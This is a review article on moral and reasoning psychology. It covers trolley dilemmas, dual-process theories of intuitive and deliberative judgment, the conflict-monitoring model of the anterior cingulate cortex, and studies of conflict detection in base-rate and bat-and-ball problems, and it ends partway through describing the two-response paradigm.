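# Conflict detection and the shift from intuitive to deliberative moral judgment

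## Moral dilemmas, intuition and deliberation

In moral psychology, conflict detection is sensitivity to the fact that a problem cues two competing answers. Researchers infer it from lower confidence, longer response times, or bodily and neural signals. People answer some moral questions at once and stop to think about others. One popular explanation is that they begin to deliberate when they register that two answers compete. Most research on this idea uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others.

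### The lever case and the footbridge case

Two sacrificial dilemmas recur throughout the literature. Both derive from Philippa Foot's and Judith Jarvis Thomson's philosophical writing about runaway trolleys in the 1960s and 1970s.

In the lever case, a trolley is out of control and heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case there is no side track. The bystander is standing on a footbridge over the line, next to a large man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. He will die and the five will live. (The bystander cannot jump instead, because she is not big enough to stop the trolley.)

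The choice in both cases is between one death and five, yet people usually judge the cases differently. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes a large web survey in which most people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, and most thought it impermissible to push the man.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the lever case and 51% endorsed it in the footbridge case, which qualifies the field's common claim that most people refuse to push. The visitors chose to take part, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the 51% is a poor guide to what people in general think. The ordering of the two cases looks much more reliable,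 because more people endorsed the sacrifice in the lever case in all 42 countries.

Awad and colleagues point to two differences between the cases. The large man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Pushing him also takes personal force, unlike pulling a lever. Other researchers emphasize physical contact or how directly the harm comes about. The dominant theory in this field is neutral among these proposals, which is possible because it is a theory of how people reach their answers.

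### What the response labels mean

Philosophers use "utilitarian" and "deontological" for families of moral theory. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences, which in the classic version means the greatest total well-being. Deontologists think some actions are wrong in themselves, whatever good would come of them. The standard example of a deontological rule is Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means.

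Psychologists borrowed the terms "utilitarian" and "deontological" from moral philosophy to name responses to sacrificial dilemmas. The utilitarian response is to choose the option that saves more people, and the deontological response is to refuse to do the harm. A person can give either response without holding the matching theory, or any moral theory.

Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, argues that someone reasoning as a utilitarian would start from a duty to maximise everyone's well-being impartially and conclude that the bystander must push the man. But when a study lets people distinguish between what is permitted and what is required, the few who approve of pushing almost always say only that the bystander may push. That answer is inconsistent with utilitarianism, which holds that the best available act is always a duty. These people also seem to want to reduce harm, which is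 a more modest aim than producing the greatest total well-being. Kahane predicted, without data at the time, that hardly any of them would push the man to save just two people, and that support for such sacrifices would collapse if the benefit were greater happiness for people who were in no danger.

A refusal is just as hard to interpret. Someone may decline to push because she believes killing is wrong regardless of the consequences, or because she finds the thought sickening, prefers to do nothing when lives are at stake, or doubts that one man's body can stop a trolley.

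Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, identify three assumptions needed to infer a person's reasoning from their answer: people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, each kind of reasoning always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes mistakes in carrying it out. If a group splits evenly over the lever case, half may have reasoned one way and half the other. The same split would also appear if everyone answered at random, or if everyone reasoned as a utilitarian and made a mistake half the time. That last possibility is far-fetched, but counting answers cannot rule it out. The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" can therefore safely describe what people chose, but claims about why they chose it need separate evidence.

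### Intuition and deliberation

Intuition is processing that yields an answer quickly and demands little of working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they think with it. Deliberation is slower, takes effort and demands more of working memory. Many authors call the two "System 1" and "System 2", or "automatic" and "controlled" processing. In Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making*, Greene, the Harvard psychologist whose theory comes next, compares the moral brain to a camera with factory presets and a manual mode. The presets are fast and efficient but inflexible, while the manual mode lets the photographer adjust the settings.

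Intuition and deliberation differ in degree, because processes can demand more or less of working memory, so the analogy makes the boundary look too sharp. The course notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* deliberately claim only that there are at least two processes, that different conditions affect when each occurs and what it produces, and that one of them makes fewer demands on attention, inhibitory control and working memory. The notes leave everything else about the processes to be discovered. Experimenters can test even this minimal version. If deliberation needs working memory and time, a demanding second task or a short deadline should hamper it and leave intuition more or less intact.

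These definitions deliberately leave out emotion, although discussions of moral intuition often assume it is involved. Kahane points out that automatic processing need not involve emotion and that effortful thought can. A speaker's sense of her own language is a textbook case of automatic processing but does not seem to involve emotion, while the feeling of being torn between two options, he suggests, arises only during effortful thought. Greene therefore makes a further claim when he includes in his theory the idea that moral intuitions are emotional.

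### Greene's corrective model

*Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (Greene, 2009) restates the original dual-process theory, in which automatic emotional responses drive deontological judgments and controlled cognitive processes drive utilitarian ones.

In the footbridge case, a woman reads that she could save five people by pushing the man. The thought of pushing him triggers a fast, involuntary negative emotional reaction, which Cushman and colleagues compare to an alarm bell. This reaction inclines her to refuse, while controlled reasoning, which can weigh five lives against one, inclines her to approve. The emotional reaction usually prevails in this conflict, and she has to override it to approve of pushing.

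People judge the lever case differently because the thought of pulling a lever triggers a weaker reaction, or none. On a literal reading of the theory, approval in the lever case still comes from controlled reasoning, which has much less to overcome there.

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) use the word "corrective" for the central assumption that a utilitarian response requires deliberate correction of an intuitive deontological one. The name "corrective model" suggests that the later answer is the right one, but the psychological model does not imply this. Greene and others have separately argued that the psychology supports utilitarianism, and a person could accept the model and reject that argument.

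Kahane notes that the model's two parts are independent. Deontological judgments could come from intuition even if utilitarian judgments did too, so evidence for the first part does not support the second. Kahane also notes that the model describes a strong tendency, with exceptions, and that it has a modest version covering only trolley-style cases and a grand version covering moral judgment in general. Greene intends the grand version, but Kahane found that most of the evidence concerned trolley-style dilemmas, especially cases like the footbridge.

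In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) accepts that his original theory needs revision. Most experiments, however, set out to test the original version.

### Serial, parallel and hybrid arrangements

The corrective model leaves open whether a person reading the footbridge case starts deliberating immediately or only if something prompts them to. Greene wrote in 2009 that the emotional response "typically out-competes" the controlled processes, which suggests that both run at the same time. Other researchers have treated the theory as a sequence in which deliberation is an optional later step.

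People who refuse to push are more informative for deciding between these readings than people who approve of pushing, who are little help. On the corrective model, those who approve must have had both answers in mind, since they overrode one to reach the other. The question is whether those who refuse noticed any reason to push.

A serial model, also called "default-interventionist", implies that many people who refuse to push one person to save five had only one answer in mind. Intuition runs first, on its own, and supplies a default answer. Deliberation starts only if something calls for it, and often nothing does, because people tend to avoid mental effort when they can. A woman who refuses without deliberating never has the thought that five lives outweigh one, because that thought would have come from deliberation. She should therefore be as quick and as confident as she would be if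 nothing favoured pushing.

Someone faced with sacrificing one person to save five might refuse first and deliberate afterwards to find reasons for her refusal, which Kahane notes is compatible with the corrective model. While looking for reasons, she could easily come to consider the five lives. The serial prediction is therefore clearest for people who stop at their first answer.

On the parallel view, both kinds of processing start as soon as she has understood the case. The chapter *On the possibility of intuitive and deliberative processes working in parallel* defends this view for moral judgment. Deliberation is slower, so the emotional reaction may determine her answer before she has finished weighing the lives. Because she has begun to weigh them, a parallel theorist expects her to notice the competing answer even though she refuses, and to feel less sure of herself as a result. Her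 awareness of the other answer depends on deliberation, so it should fade if a second task occupies her working memory.

The serial and parallel arrangements both assume that only deliberation can produce the utilitarian response. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this assumption "exclusivity" and argues that it has no solid ground. Without it, a hybrid arrangement is possible, in which reading the footbridge case cues at least two intuitions, one against pushing the man and one in favour of saving the five. These intuitions compete before any deliberation, which may or may not follow. Someone who refuses to push the man should still notice the competing answer, even with their working memory full, because producing that answer took no deliberation.

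The hybrid model also allows that some people who approve of pushing do so without correcting their first response. Saving the five may have been their first thought, and the stronger one from the start.

A small drop in confidence or a slightly slower answer would count as noticing the conflict, provided that it came from competition between the answers and not from, say, a longer text. The woman need not be able to explain the case for pushing, or even have consciously considered it. Such signs in people who refuse to push would be evidence against the serial account, but they would not distinguish the parallel account from the hybrid one. To do that, an experimenter has to obstruct deliberation and see whether the signs persist.

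### What the evidence has to answer

The arrangement of intuition and deliberation affects what could switch a person from a quick answer to deliberation and back. In a serial arrangement, conflict between the two answers would be an odd trigger, because if intuition supplies only the refusal, the refusal has nothing to conflict with until deliberation has already begun. A parallel arrangement needs no trigger, but it has people deliberate about everything. In a hybrid arrangement, competition between intuitions could trigger deliberation, much as in the conflict-monitoring theory, where a brain system measures competition between responses and signals for more control when it is high. The first thing to establish is therefore what starts deliberation, and whether conflict is enough.

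The next question is what deliberation changes. Under the corrective model, it should move people from refusing to approving. It might instead move them in both directions, or mostly leave their judgments unchanged but give them better reasons for those judgments.

Response times and confidence ratings cannot by themselves show whether a change in moral judgment is an improvement. If someone at first refuses to push the man in the footbridge case, then approves of pushing him after a minute's thought, an experimenter can record that her answer changed. To say that it got better, the experimenter also needs a standard for a good answer, and moral philosophers disagree about what that is.

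## Conflict monitoring and the anterior cingulate cortex

If competition between two answers makes a person stop and think, something in her brain must first register the competition. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed a mechanism for this in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*. They were writing about cognitive control, the processes that keep someone on task despite habit or distraction, rather than about morality. Psychologists had good models of what control does once engaged, but hardly any account of what engages it. Botvinick and colleagues complained that without such an account, control is a homunculus that "just knows" when to intervene.

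In 2001, Botvinick and his colleagues proposed that conflict between mental processes signals a need for more control. Control serves largely to stop these processes from interfering with one another, so interference probably means there is too little of it. They proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) detects this conflict. The ACC lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and curves around the front of the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Three years later, Greene and his collaborators used the idea to explain what happens when people face a hard moral dilemma.

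### Conflict in the Stroop task

In the Stroop task, a participant sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink colour. People do this more slowly than when the word matches the colour or when they name the colour of a row of Xs.

In the model that Botvinick and colleagues used, the word and the ink colour each send activation along their own pathway to the same two response units, one for saying "red" and one for saying "green". The word pathway is stronger because people have had far more practice reading words than naming colours. In Princeton University's software version, *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, the connections into the response units have a weight of 2.5 for words and 1.5 for colours. The model would read the word by default, so another unit, which represents the instruction to name the colour, sends extra activation down the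 colour pathway. Theorists locate this unit in the prefrontal cortex.

With the boost from the colour-naming unit, "green" usually wins, but for a while both response units are active and inhibit each other. A conflict monitor, which represents the ACC, measures their joint activity. When that activity is high, the monitor signals for more control and the colour-naming unit sends a stronger boost, so the next mismatched word causes less interference. When it is low, the boost weakens again.

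### How much conflict there is

Botvinick and colleagues define conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. To measure it they borrowed a quantity called energy from the physicist John Hopfield's work on neural networks. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, give the formula as

E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two responses and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so the weight is negative and the minus sign in front makes the total positive. The double sum includes every pair twice. Blais and colleagues count each pair once and set every weight to −1, which leaves just the product of the two activations:

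- With activations of 0.9 and 0.1, conflict is 0.09.
- With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.25.
- With 0.9 and 0.9, it is 0.81.

Conflict is greater when competing responses are evenly matched. Activations of 0.5 and 0.5 produce almost three times as much conflict as 0.9 and 0.1, although the totals are the same. Conflict also increases with strength, so two strong responses conflict more than two middling ones. Adding a third response at 0.5 increases conflict from 0.25 to 0.75, because there are then three competing pairs instead of one. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had listed these properties decades earlier as ones that any measure of conflict should have.

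If only one response is active, conflict is zero, however strong that response is. On the serial account, that would be true of many people who refuse to push the man in the footbridge case. Someone strongly drawn both ways would have a great deal of conflict, while someone lukewarm about both answers would have little, even though she might be just as undecided. (This is only an illustration. Nobody has a way to read the activation of a moral answer off a brain scan and put it into the formula.)

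### From conflict to control

Botvinick and colleagues turned conflict into control with a second equation:

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

Here C(t) is the level of control on trial t and E(t) is the conflict on that trial. The constants α and β only convert conflict to the scale on which the model measures control. The parameter λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how long conflict on past trials continues to affect control.

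With λ at 0.5, half of the new control setting comes from the latest trial. Botvinick and colleagues used this value to reproduce the finding that, when people identify a letter flanked by distracting letters, the distractors interfere less right after a trial on which they conflicted with the target. With λ at 0.95, the latest trial contributes only 5%, so control follows the long-run average. With this value, the model reproduced a slower adjustment, in which Stroop interference shrinks when a list contains many mismatched words.

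Both adjustments take effect on later trials. The mechanism would have to work slightly differently in a moral dilemma, such as the crying baby or footbridge case, because the conflict a person feels would need to raise control in time to affect her answer to that same dilemma. The theory allows this, but the behaviour that Botvinick and colleagues simulated does not demonstrate it.

People show a larger Stroop effect for particular words that usually match their ink colour than for words that usually do not, even when half of the whole list matches. Blais and colleagues found that a model in which conflict adjusts attention to all colours at once could not reproduce this difference. Its Stroop effect was 164.2 processing cycles for the mostly matching words and 163.5 for the others. When they let conflict adjust attention to each colour separately, the effects were 191.5 and 161.3 cycles.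 Conflict monitoring could therefore still explain the difference if it adjusted attention to individual colours.

### The evidence from simple tasks

By 2001 researchers had seen ACC activity in many different tasks, and Botvinick and colleagues argued that conflict was the common factor. Some of these tasks, like the Stroop task, require people to override a habit, but others do not. For example, the ACC was more active when participants heard or read a noun and thought of a verb to go with it than when they repeated the noun. The difference disappeared once they had rehearsed their answers to the same list, and returned with a new list. This is probably because a new noun brings several competing verbs to mind.

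Because of this breadth, moral psychologists cannot infer from ACC activity what kind of processes produced the competing answers, even if the activity always signals conflict. The conflict could be between deliberation and intuition or, as the hybrid model supposes, between two intuitions.

In *Parsing executive processes*, Carter, Macdonald and colleagues (2000) tested whether the ACC exerts control rather than monitoring conflict. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect and rather slow measure of neural activity, and varied how often mismatched words appeared in a Stroop task. When such words are frequent, people concentrate hard on the ink, so control is high and conflict is low. If the ACC exerted control, it should have been most active then. Instead, its activity on mismatched words was higher in the blocks where they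 were rare, when people were less focused and conflict was greater.

That result is consistent with conflict monitoring, but it does not show that anything acts on the monitor's signal. Critics had doubted whether people adjust their control after conflict. Part of the apparent adjustment might come from repetition, since people respond faster to a stimulus they have just seen. Kerns, Cohen and colleagues, in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, controlled for repetition in a Stroop task and found that conflict-related activity in the ACC still predicted greater prefrontal activity. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to providing evidence of a trigger, but the finding is a correlation between two brain signals. Quinlan and Cohen, however, regard the original interpretation of the behavioural data behind the theory as discredited.

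### Greene's imaging studies

Greene's first imaging study of moral judgment, published in 2001, did not implicate the ACC. He and his colleagues compared "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, with "impersonal" ones, such as the lever case. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Earlier studies had linked all three areas to emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in frontal and parietal areas associated with working memory. Participants were also slow to call the harmful act appropriate in personal dilemmas, and the researchers compared this delay to Stroop interference.

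As Quinlan and Cohen point out, the brain differences were between kinds of scenario. The study did not show that approving and refusing involve different regions. In a later review, *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene concedes that the dilemmas within each set varied. He also no longer claims that the regions more active for personal dilemmas are where emotion happens. These regions belong to the default mode network, which is most reliably active when people think about things not in front of them, such as the past, the future or a hypothetical scene. He suggests that personal dilemmas may simply be easier to picture vividly.

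Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, looked for conflict within the personal dilemmas, using the crying baby dilemma as their leading example. Enemy soldiers are searching a village for survivors, and a parent is hiding with a group of townspeople when her baby starts to cry. She can save the others by smothering the baby; otherwise the soldiers will hear it and kill everyone, including the baby. The researchers expected emotion and reasoning to favor opposite answers, as in the footbridge case, but neither to prevail easily.

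They compared difficult personal dilemmas with easy ones, treating a long response time as the mark of difficulty. Difficult dilemmas were associated with more activity in the ACC and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), a region on the outer side of the frontal lobes that researchers associate with abstract reasoning and control. The study also compared trials on which people approved of the harm with trials on which they refused. Several frontal and parietal regions, including part of the DLPFC, were more active when people approved, which was the utilitarian response.

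The comparison between answers also found more activity for utilitarian responses in a region towards the back of the cingulate, which the researchers had associated with emotion. They acknowledged that this challenged the "overly simple view" that utilitarian judgment depends on cognition and refusal on emotion, but thought their broader theory could account for it. Quinlan and Cohen take this response as a sign that the theory can accommodate almost any pattern of activation. They also note that the 2004 study did not report more activity in emotional regions when people refused, and relied on the 2001 study for that part of the theory.

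Greene, Nystrom and colleagues measured people's answers, their response times, and differences in blood oxygen between groups of trials. From these they inferred that people answered some dilemmas slowly because two answers competed, that one answer came from emotion and the other from reasoning, that the ACC detected the competition, and that the DLPFC then helped to resolve it in favour of the utilitarian answer. Each inference is reasonable if the conflict-monitoring theory and the corrective model are both true, but the scans do not independently establish any of the inferences.

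The Stroop experiment by Carter and colleagues could separate monitoring from control because its design made conflict high when control was low. In Greene's difficult dilemmas, however, activity rose in the ACC and the DLPFC together. This could mean that conflict detected in the ACC led the DLPFC to increase control, or simply that hard problems increase activity across much of the frontal cortex.

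### Utilitarian or counterintuitive?

In personal dilemmas such as the crying baby, the utilitarian answer saves more people but is also counterintuitive, meaning that most people do not find it immediately compelling. Extra brain activity on utilitarian trials could therefore reflect either property.

A later fMRI experiment separated these properties by adding dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. For example, most people see at once that someone may tell a small lie to prevent a serious harm, so a strict deontologist who refuses to lie has to resist the intuitive answer.

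The experimenters found that counterintuitive judgments, whether utilitarian or deontological, were more difficult and were associated with more activity in the rostral (forward) part of the ACC. Intuitive judgments were associated with activity in visual and premotor cortex. Most of the neural differences in these dilemmas corresponded to whether a judgment was intuitive, and the experimenters found no support for the claim that utilitarian and deontological judgments are generally associated with distinct neural systems.

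If refusing to tell a helpful lie engages the ACC as approving of a sacrifice does, the link between control and utilitarian answers is considerably weaker, because the extra processing may be needed to go against any intuition, whatever its content. This is a problem for the broad version of the corrective model, which ties utilitarian judgment in general to controlled reasoning. A narrower version, limited to cases like the footbridge, is easier to defend because the utilitarian answer in those cases usually is the counterintuitive one.

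Two details limit how far the experiment supports the conflict-monitoring theory. It classed an answer as intuitive if most people find it compelling, so a participant who gave a counterintuitive answer may not have had to overcome an intuition of her own. The activity was also in the rostral ACC, whereas Botvinick and colleagues built their case mainly on a part further back, above the fibres joining the hemispheres, and noted that other researchers think the ACC has functionally different parts. The experimenters suggested that the rostral activity might reflect emotional conflict, which is plausible, but emotional conflict is not the competition between responses that the Stroop model measures.

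### Inferring a process from a brain region

All of these interpretations involve reverse inference, or reasoning from activity in a brain region to the mental process that supposedly caused it. Greene inferred that difficult dilemmas involved conflict because the ACC was active during them and is also active when people experience conflict.

The strength of such an inference depends on how often the region is active when the process is absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher starts out thinking it 50% likely that a task involves conflict, and that the ACC is active in 90% of tasks that do. If it is also active in 60% of tasks that do not, finding ACC activity should raise her estimate only to 60%:

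0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

If the ACC were active in only 10% of tasks without conflict, the same scan would raise her estimate to 90%.

The philosopher Colin Klein applies this worry to imaging studies of moral judgment, and Quinlan and Cohen endorse his argument. Regions such as the DLPFC are involved in many kinds of thought, so their activity is poor evidence of which kind is occurring. Klein concludes that unless the regions are specific to emotion or cognition, the imaging evidence is "an extremely weak test of the dual-track hypothesis".

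Defenders of conflict monitoring can reply that the ACC is rarely active without conflict. Botvinick and colleagues knew that it was active in tasks involving language, memory, perception and movement, and argued that nearly all of these tasks involve conflict. If they are right, ACC activity is strong evidence of conflict, but the term "conflict" has to be very broad. For instance, ACC activity also rises when people memorize longer lists of words, and the explanations Botvinick and colleagues considered included errors, competition during recall and interference between words held in memory. They proposed an experiment to test the last of these, so the idea has some testable content. But if almost any demanding task counts as involving conflict, learning that a moral dilemma involves conflict adds little to learning that the dilemma is hard.

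Greene has moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. In his review, he argues that morality has no dedicated brain systems and relies on those the brain uses for everything else. He describes the early scans as initial support and considers studies of patients with emotional deficits more direct evidence. However, those studies address whether emotion drives people's refusals and do not clarify the role of the ACC.

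### Errors, effort and time

Quinlan and Cohen prefer a different interpretation, that the ACC checks for errors. Greene and his colleagues considered this idea in 2004 but replied that responses to moral dilemmas are not errors. Quinlan and Cohen find the reply unconvincing, because someone can make a moral error by her own standards. A person who wants to do what is best for everyone may misjudge what that is, and a mind prone to such mistakes would benefit from checking for them.

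A moral judgment can be an error even if there is no agreed moral truth. But the error-detection account is less opposed to the conflict account than it seems, because detecting an error requires something to compare the answer with, and a second answer based on the same reading of the case is an obvious candidate. Botvinick and colleagues had already tried to explain responses to errors as conflict. In fast tasks, people often respond before they have finished processing the stimulus, so the correct response becomes active just as they make the wrong one. Scalp recordings show a distinctive signal, the error-related negativity, which peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds after the muscles begin to move and probably comes from the ACC.

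One experiment favours the conflict explanation. Participants who had to wait two seconds before responding still made errors, but the signal did not follow them. A brief overlap between two responses has probably resolved by then, which would explain why the signal disappeared even though the errors did not. The same finding makes the theory awkward to extend to moral dilemmas. People can spend much longer than two seconds on a hard case, so the conflict would have to last longer than the split-second overlap that explains slips in a letter task.

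A more mundane explanation is time on task. If the ACC is equally active during every second of work on any problem, a twelve-second judgment will still tend to produce a larger fMRI response than a four-second one, even with no difference in conflict, because the signal is slow and builds up. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues defined difficulty by response time, so their comparison of difficult and easy dilemmas also compared long judgments with short ones. The experiment on counterintuitive answers is open to a similar objection, since those answers were also the more difficult ones.

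Time on task could also explain the Stroop evidence. Carter and colleagues' participants responded more slowly to mismatched words when these were rare, and ACC activity was also higher in that condition. Time on task is less able to explain the ACC response to errors, which is larger than the response to correct answers even though errors in easy tasks tend to be faster. Something other than duration therefore seems to affect the ACC in simple tasks. Comparing difficult and easy moral dilemmas does not separate the effect of duration from other effects in this way.

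In some theories, the ACC does more than register conflict. According to the expected value of control theory, for instance, it estimates whether further mental effort would be worthwhile, and conflict is only one input to that estimate.

### A trigger or a correlate of difficulty

To show that the ACC triggers deliberation, researchers would need to show that activity there comes before the extra thinking and predicts it, among cases that are otherwise equally hard. Greene and his colleagues did not test this when they compared difficult and easy dilemmas. They sorted the judgments by how long people had taken, and then looked at which regions had been more active.

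Scalp recordings have the necessary time resolution, and Greene's review describes one such experiment. Footbridge-like dilemmas produced a stronger early response, and its source was consistent with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Lever-like dilemmas produced more utilitarian answers and a stronger later response, consistent with the control network. These results support the idea that a fast reaction precedes slower processing, but they do not show a conflict signal between the two. If conflict triggered control, one might have expected the later response to be stronger in the footbridge-like dilemmas, where conflict is supposed to be greater.

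The cingulate findings are therefore best read as a correlate of difficulty in moral judgment. The claim that the ACC also starts deliberation is extrapolated from the Stroop task, where the evidence is stronger but still correlational. In a moral version of the experiment by Kerns and colleagues, participants would give a quick answer in the scanner and then keep thinking if they wished. Researchers would match the quick answers for response time and test whether ACC activity during those answers predicts who keeps thinking.

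## How reasoning research found conflict detection without deliberation

Psychologists who study reasoning have long asked whether people who give a wrong answer notice that anything is wrong with it. This is easier to test than the same question about moral judgment, because problems in logic and statistics have accepted correct answers. The answer also bears on whether conflict could start deliberation, since people would have to register the competing answer before they deliberate.

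### A base-rate problem and its no-conflict version

A researcher has tested 995 engineers and 5 lawyers, and picks one of them at random. The person picked is Paul, who is argumentative, dresses well and enjoys speaking in public. Is Paul more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer?

Most people answer "lawyer" to problems of this kind, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous in the 1970s. But the group sizes, or base rates, favour "engineer" by 199 to 1. "Lawyer" would be the better answer only if the description were more than 199 times as likely to fit a lawyer as an engineer. Suppose it is four times as likely. The probability that Paul is a lawyer is then

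(5 × 4) / (5 × 4 + 995 × 1) = 20 / 1,015 ≈ 2%

Researchers make the groups lopsided and the descriptions mild so that the correct answer is hard to dispute. Franssens and De Neys (2009) point out in *The effortless nature of conflict detection during thinking* that someone who hears about a football fan from a sample of 70 women and 30 men may well be right to answer "man". If the description is of the Pope, the group sizes do not matter.

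The no-conflict version keeps Paul's description but swaps the numbers, so that there are 5 engineers and 995 lawyers. Now the description and the group sizes both favour "lawyer". If a participant answers "lawyer" both times and ignores the group sizes, the two problems are the same to her, and she should be equally quick and confident on both. If she is slower or less sure when there are 995 engineers, the numbers must have affected her, even though she still gave the wrong answer. Half the participants see Paul among engineers and half see him among lawyers, so the difference cannot come from his description.

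The comparison is ambiguous. She might be less confident in the first version because the group sizes count against her answer, or more confident in the second because they support it. Either way she has taken in the group sizes, but only the first explanation would involve a sense of conflict.

### Doubt behind wrong answers

De Neys and Glumicic (2008) asked people to think aloud while they solved base-rate problems. Those who gave the stereotyped answer mentioned the group sizes in fewer than 6% of cases, as if they had not noticed any conflict. But in a surprise memory test after a short break, participants easily remembered which group had been larger in the conflict problems, and did no better than chance on the no-conflict problems. This was true even of people who had answered every conflict problem wrongly.

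In a further experiment, the group sizes disappeared when the description came up, and participants could hold down a button to see them again. They spent longer looking back at these sizes in conflict problems. *Conflict detection in dual-process theory* (Pennycook, 2011) cites the same work for the finding that people reason longer about these problems.

Checking the numbers again could itself be a form of deliberation, so these results do not show that people noticed the conflict without it. Franssens and De Neys tested whether noticing the conflict requires deliberation by giving 74 psychology students 12 problems each. To take up working memory, they had half the students remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid during each problem. These students made more reasoning errors, but they remembered the group sizes from the conflict problems as well as the other students did,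 and better than those from the no-conflict problems. If noticing the conflict had depended on deliberation, remembering the dots should have weakened this recall advantage.

Memory is an indirect measure, though. One problem describes Mario, a charming young man who loves his mother's spaghetti, in a sample of 994 Swedes and 6 Italians. A student might remember this combination because it is odd, without feeling torn between two answers.

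Confidence is a more direct measure. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, asked people how sure they were of their answers to base-rate problems and to problems that invite the conjunction fallacy. This fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. On both kinds of problem, people were less confident when their intuitive answer was wrong than when it was right. Younger reasoners did not show this difference, so it may depend on knowledge that people acquire as they grow up.

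The bat-and-ball problem gives a similar result without any stereotypes. It asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013), compared this problem with a control that people have no reason to simplify. In one version, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so the obvious answer of 90 cents is right. People who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong were less sure of that answer than of their answer to the control.

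The control also avoids the ambiguity in the base-rate comparison, because it does not give people two separate reasons for the same answer. But it introduces another ambiguity, since people may be less confident simply because "costs $1 more than the ball" is harder to understand than "costs $2".

A 2025 editorial, *Metareasoning*, describes two newer studies that seem to contradict the evidence for conflict detection. People who gave wrong answers were more overconfident on problems that suggest a tempting wrong answer than on "no-conflict" problems, and the editorial concludes that they generally do not realise there is a correct alternative. But the no-conflict problems in those studies suggested no intuitive answer, whereas in De Neys's controls the intuitive answer is correct. Both results can therefore be true, since someone may be less sure of "10 cents" than of a correct intuitive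 answer, yet surer of it than of an answer she had to work out.

Someone can also doubt "10 cents" without having thought of "5 cents". The drop in confidence is good evidence that people sense a problem with their answer, but weaker evidence that they have a particular alternative in mind. Researchers also disagree about how aware people are of the conflict they detect. Franssens and De Neys describe the detection as implicit, while Newman (2017) challenges that interpretation of the base-rate task in *Explicitly Aware of Conflict*.

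### Brain activity during wrong answers

If people register the conflict even when they answer wrongly, brain measures might show it too. In *Smarter Than We Think*, De Neys, Vartanian and Goel (2008) scanned people as they solved base-rate problems. They looked for signs of conflict detection in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) and also measured activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which they took to inhibit unwanted responses. The lateral prefrontal cortex was active specifically when people avoided the stereotyped answer. The ACC was active on conflict problems even when people gave the stereotyped answer, but not on no-conflict problems.

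This is better evidence than Greene's comparison of difficult and easy moral dilemmas, because the researchers defined conflict by how they built the problems rather than by how long people took. It also separates the ACC from the prefrontal region, which Greene's comparison could not do. But time on task could still account for some of the extra ACC activity, because people tend to spend longer on conflict problems even when they get them wrong.

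Bago, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and slow thinking*, used scalp recordings to find out how early people respond to conflict. Conflict problems produced a larger N2 (a negative wave) and a larger P3 (a positive wave) than no-conflict problems. Both waves usually peak within about half a second of the stimulus. That leaves very little time to deliberate about probabilities, so people had probably related the group sizes to the description intuitively. But both waves also respond to unexpected events in general, so the recordings could reflect surprise at the numbers more than competition between two answers.

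### The two-response paradigm

All these measures concern doubt about a wrong answer, so they do not show whether intuition can also produce the correct one. People who answer such problems correctly tend to take longer, which had seemed to suggest that it cannot. But they may have deliberated from the start without ever having the wrong answer in mind. To find out which answer came to mind first, an experimenter has to ask for one before the person has time to deliberate.

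Valerie Thompson and her colleagues did this by asking people for the first answer that came to mind and then letting them reconsider. People rarely changed their answers. A critic could object that some participants had ignored the instruction and deliberated before giving the first answer, so Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic*, made that harder. With both of their obstacles in place, a base-rate trial begins like this:

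1. The participant sees a pattern of four dots for two seconds and has to remember it.
2. The names of two groups appear, such as clowns and accountants, followed by a one-word description of a person, such as "funny".
3. The group sizes and the question appear together. The participant has three seconds to click on an answer, and the screen turns yellow after two.
4. She rates her confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.
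5. The same problem appears again. She can think for as long as she likes before giving a final answer and a second confidence rating.

Bago and De Neys chose the deadline by having 52 other people read the problems and click on an answer at random. This took 2.9 seconds on average for base-rate problems, so the three-second deadline leaves little time for anything but reading and clicking.

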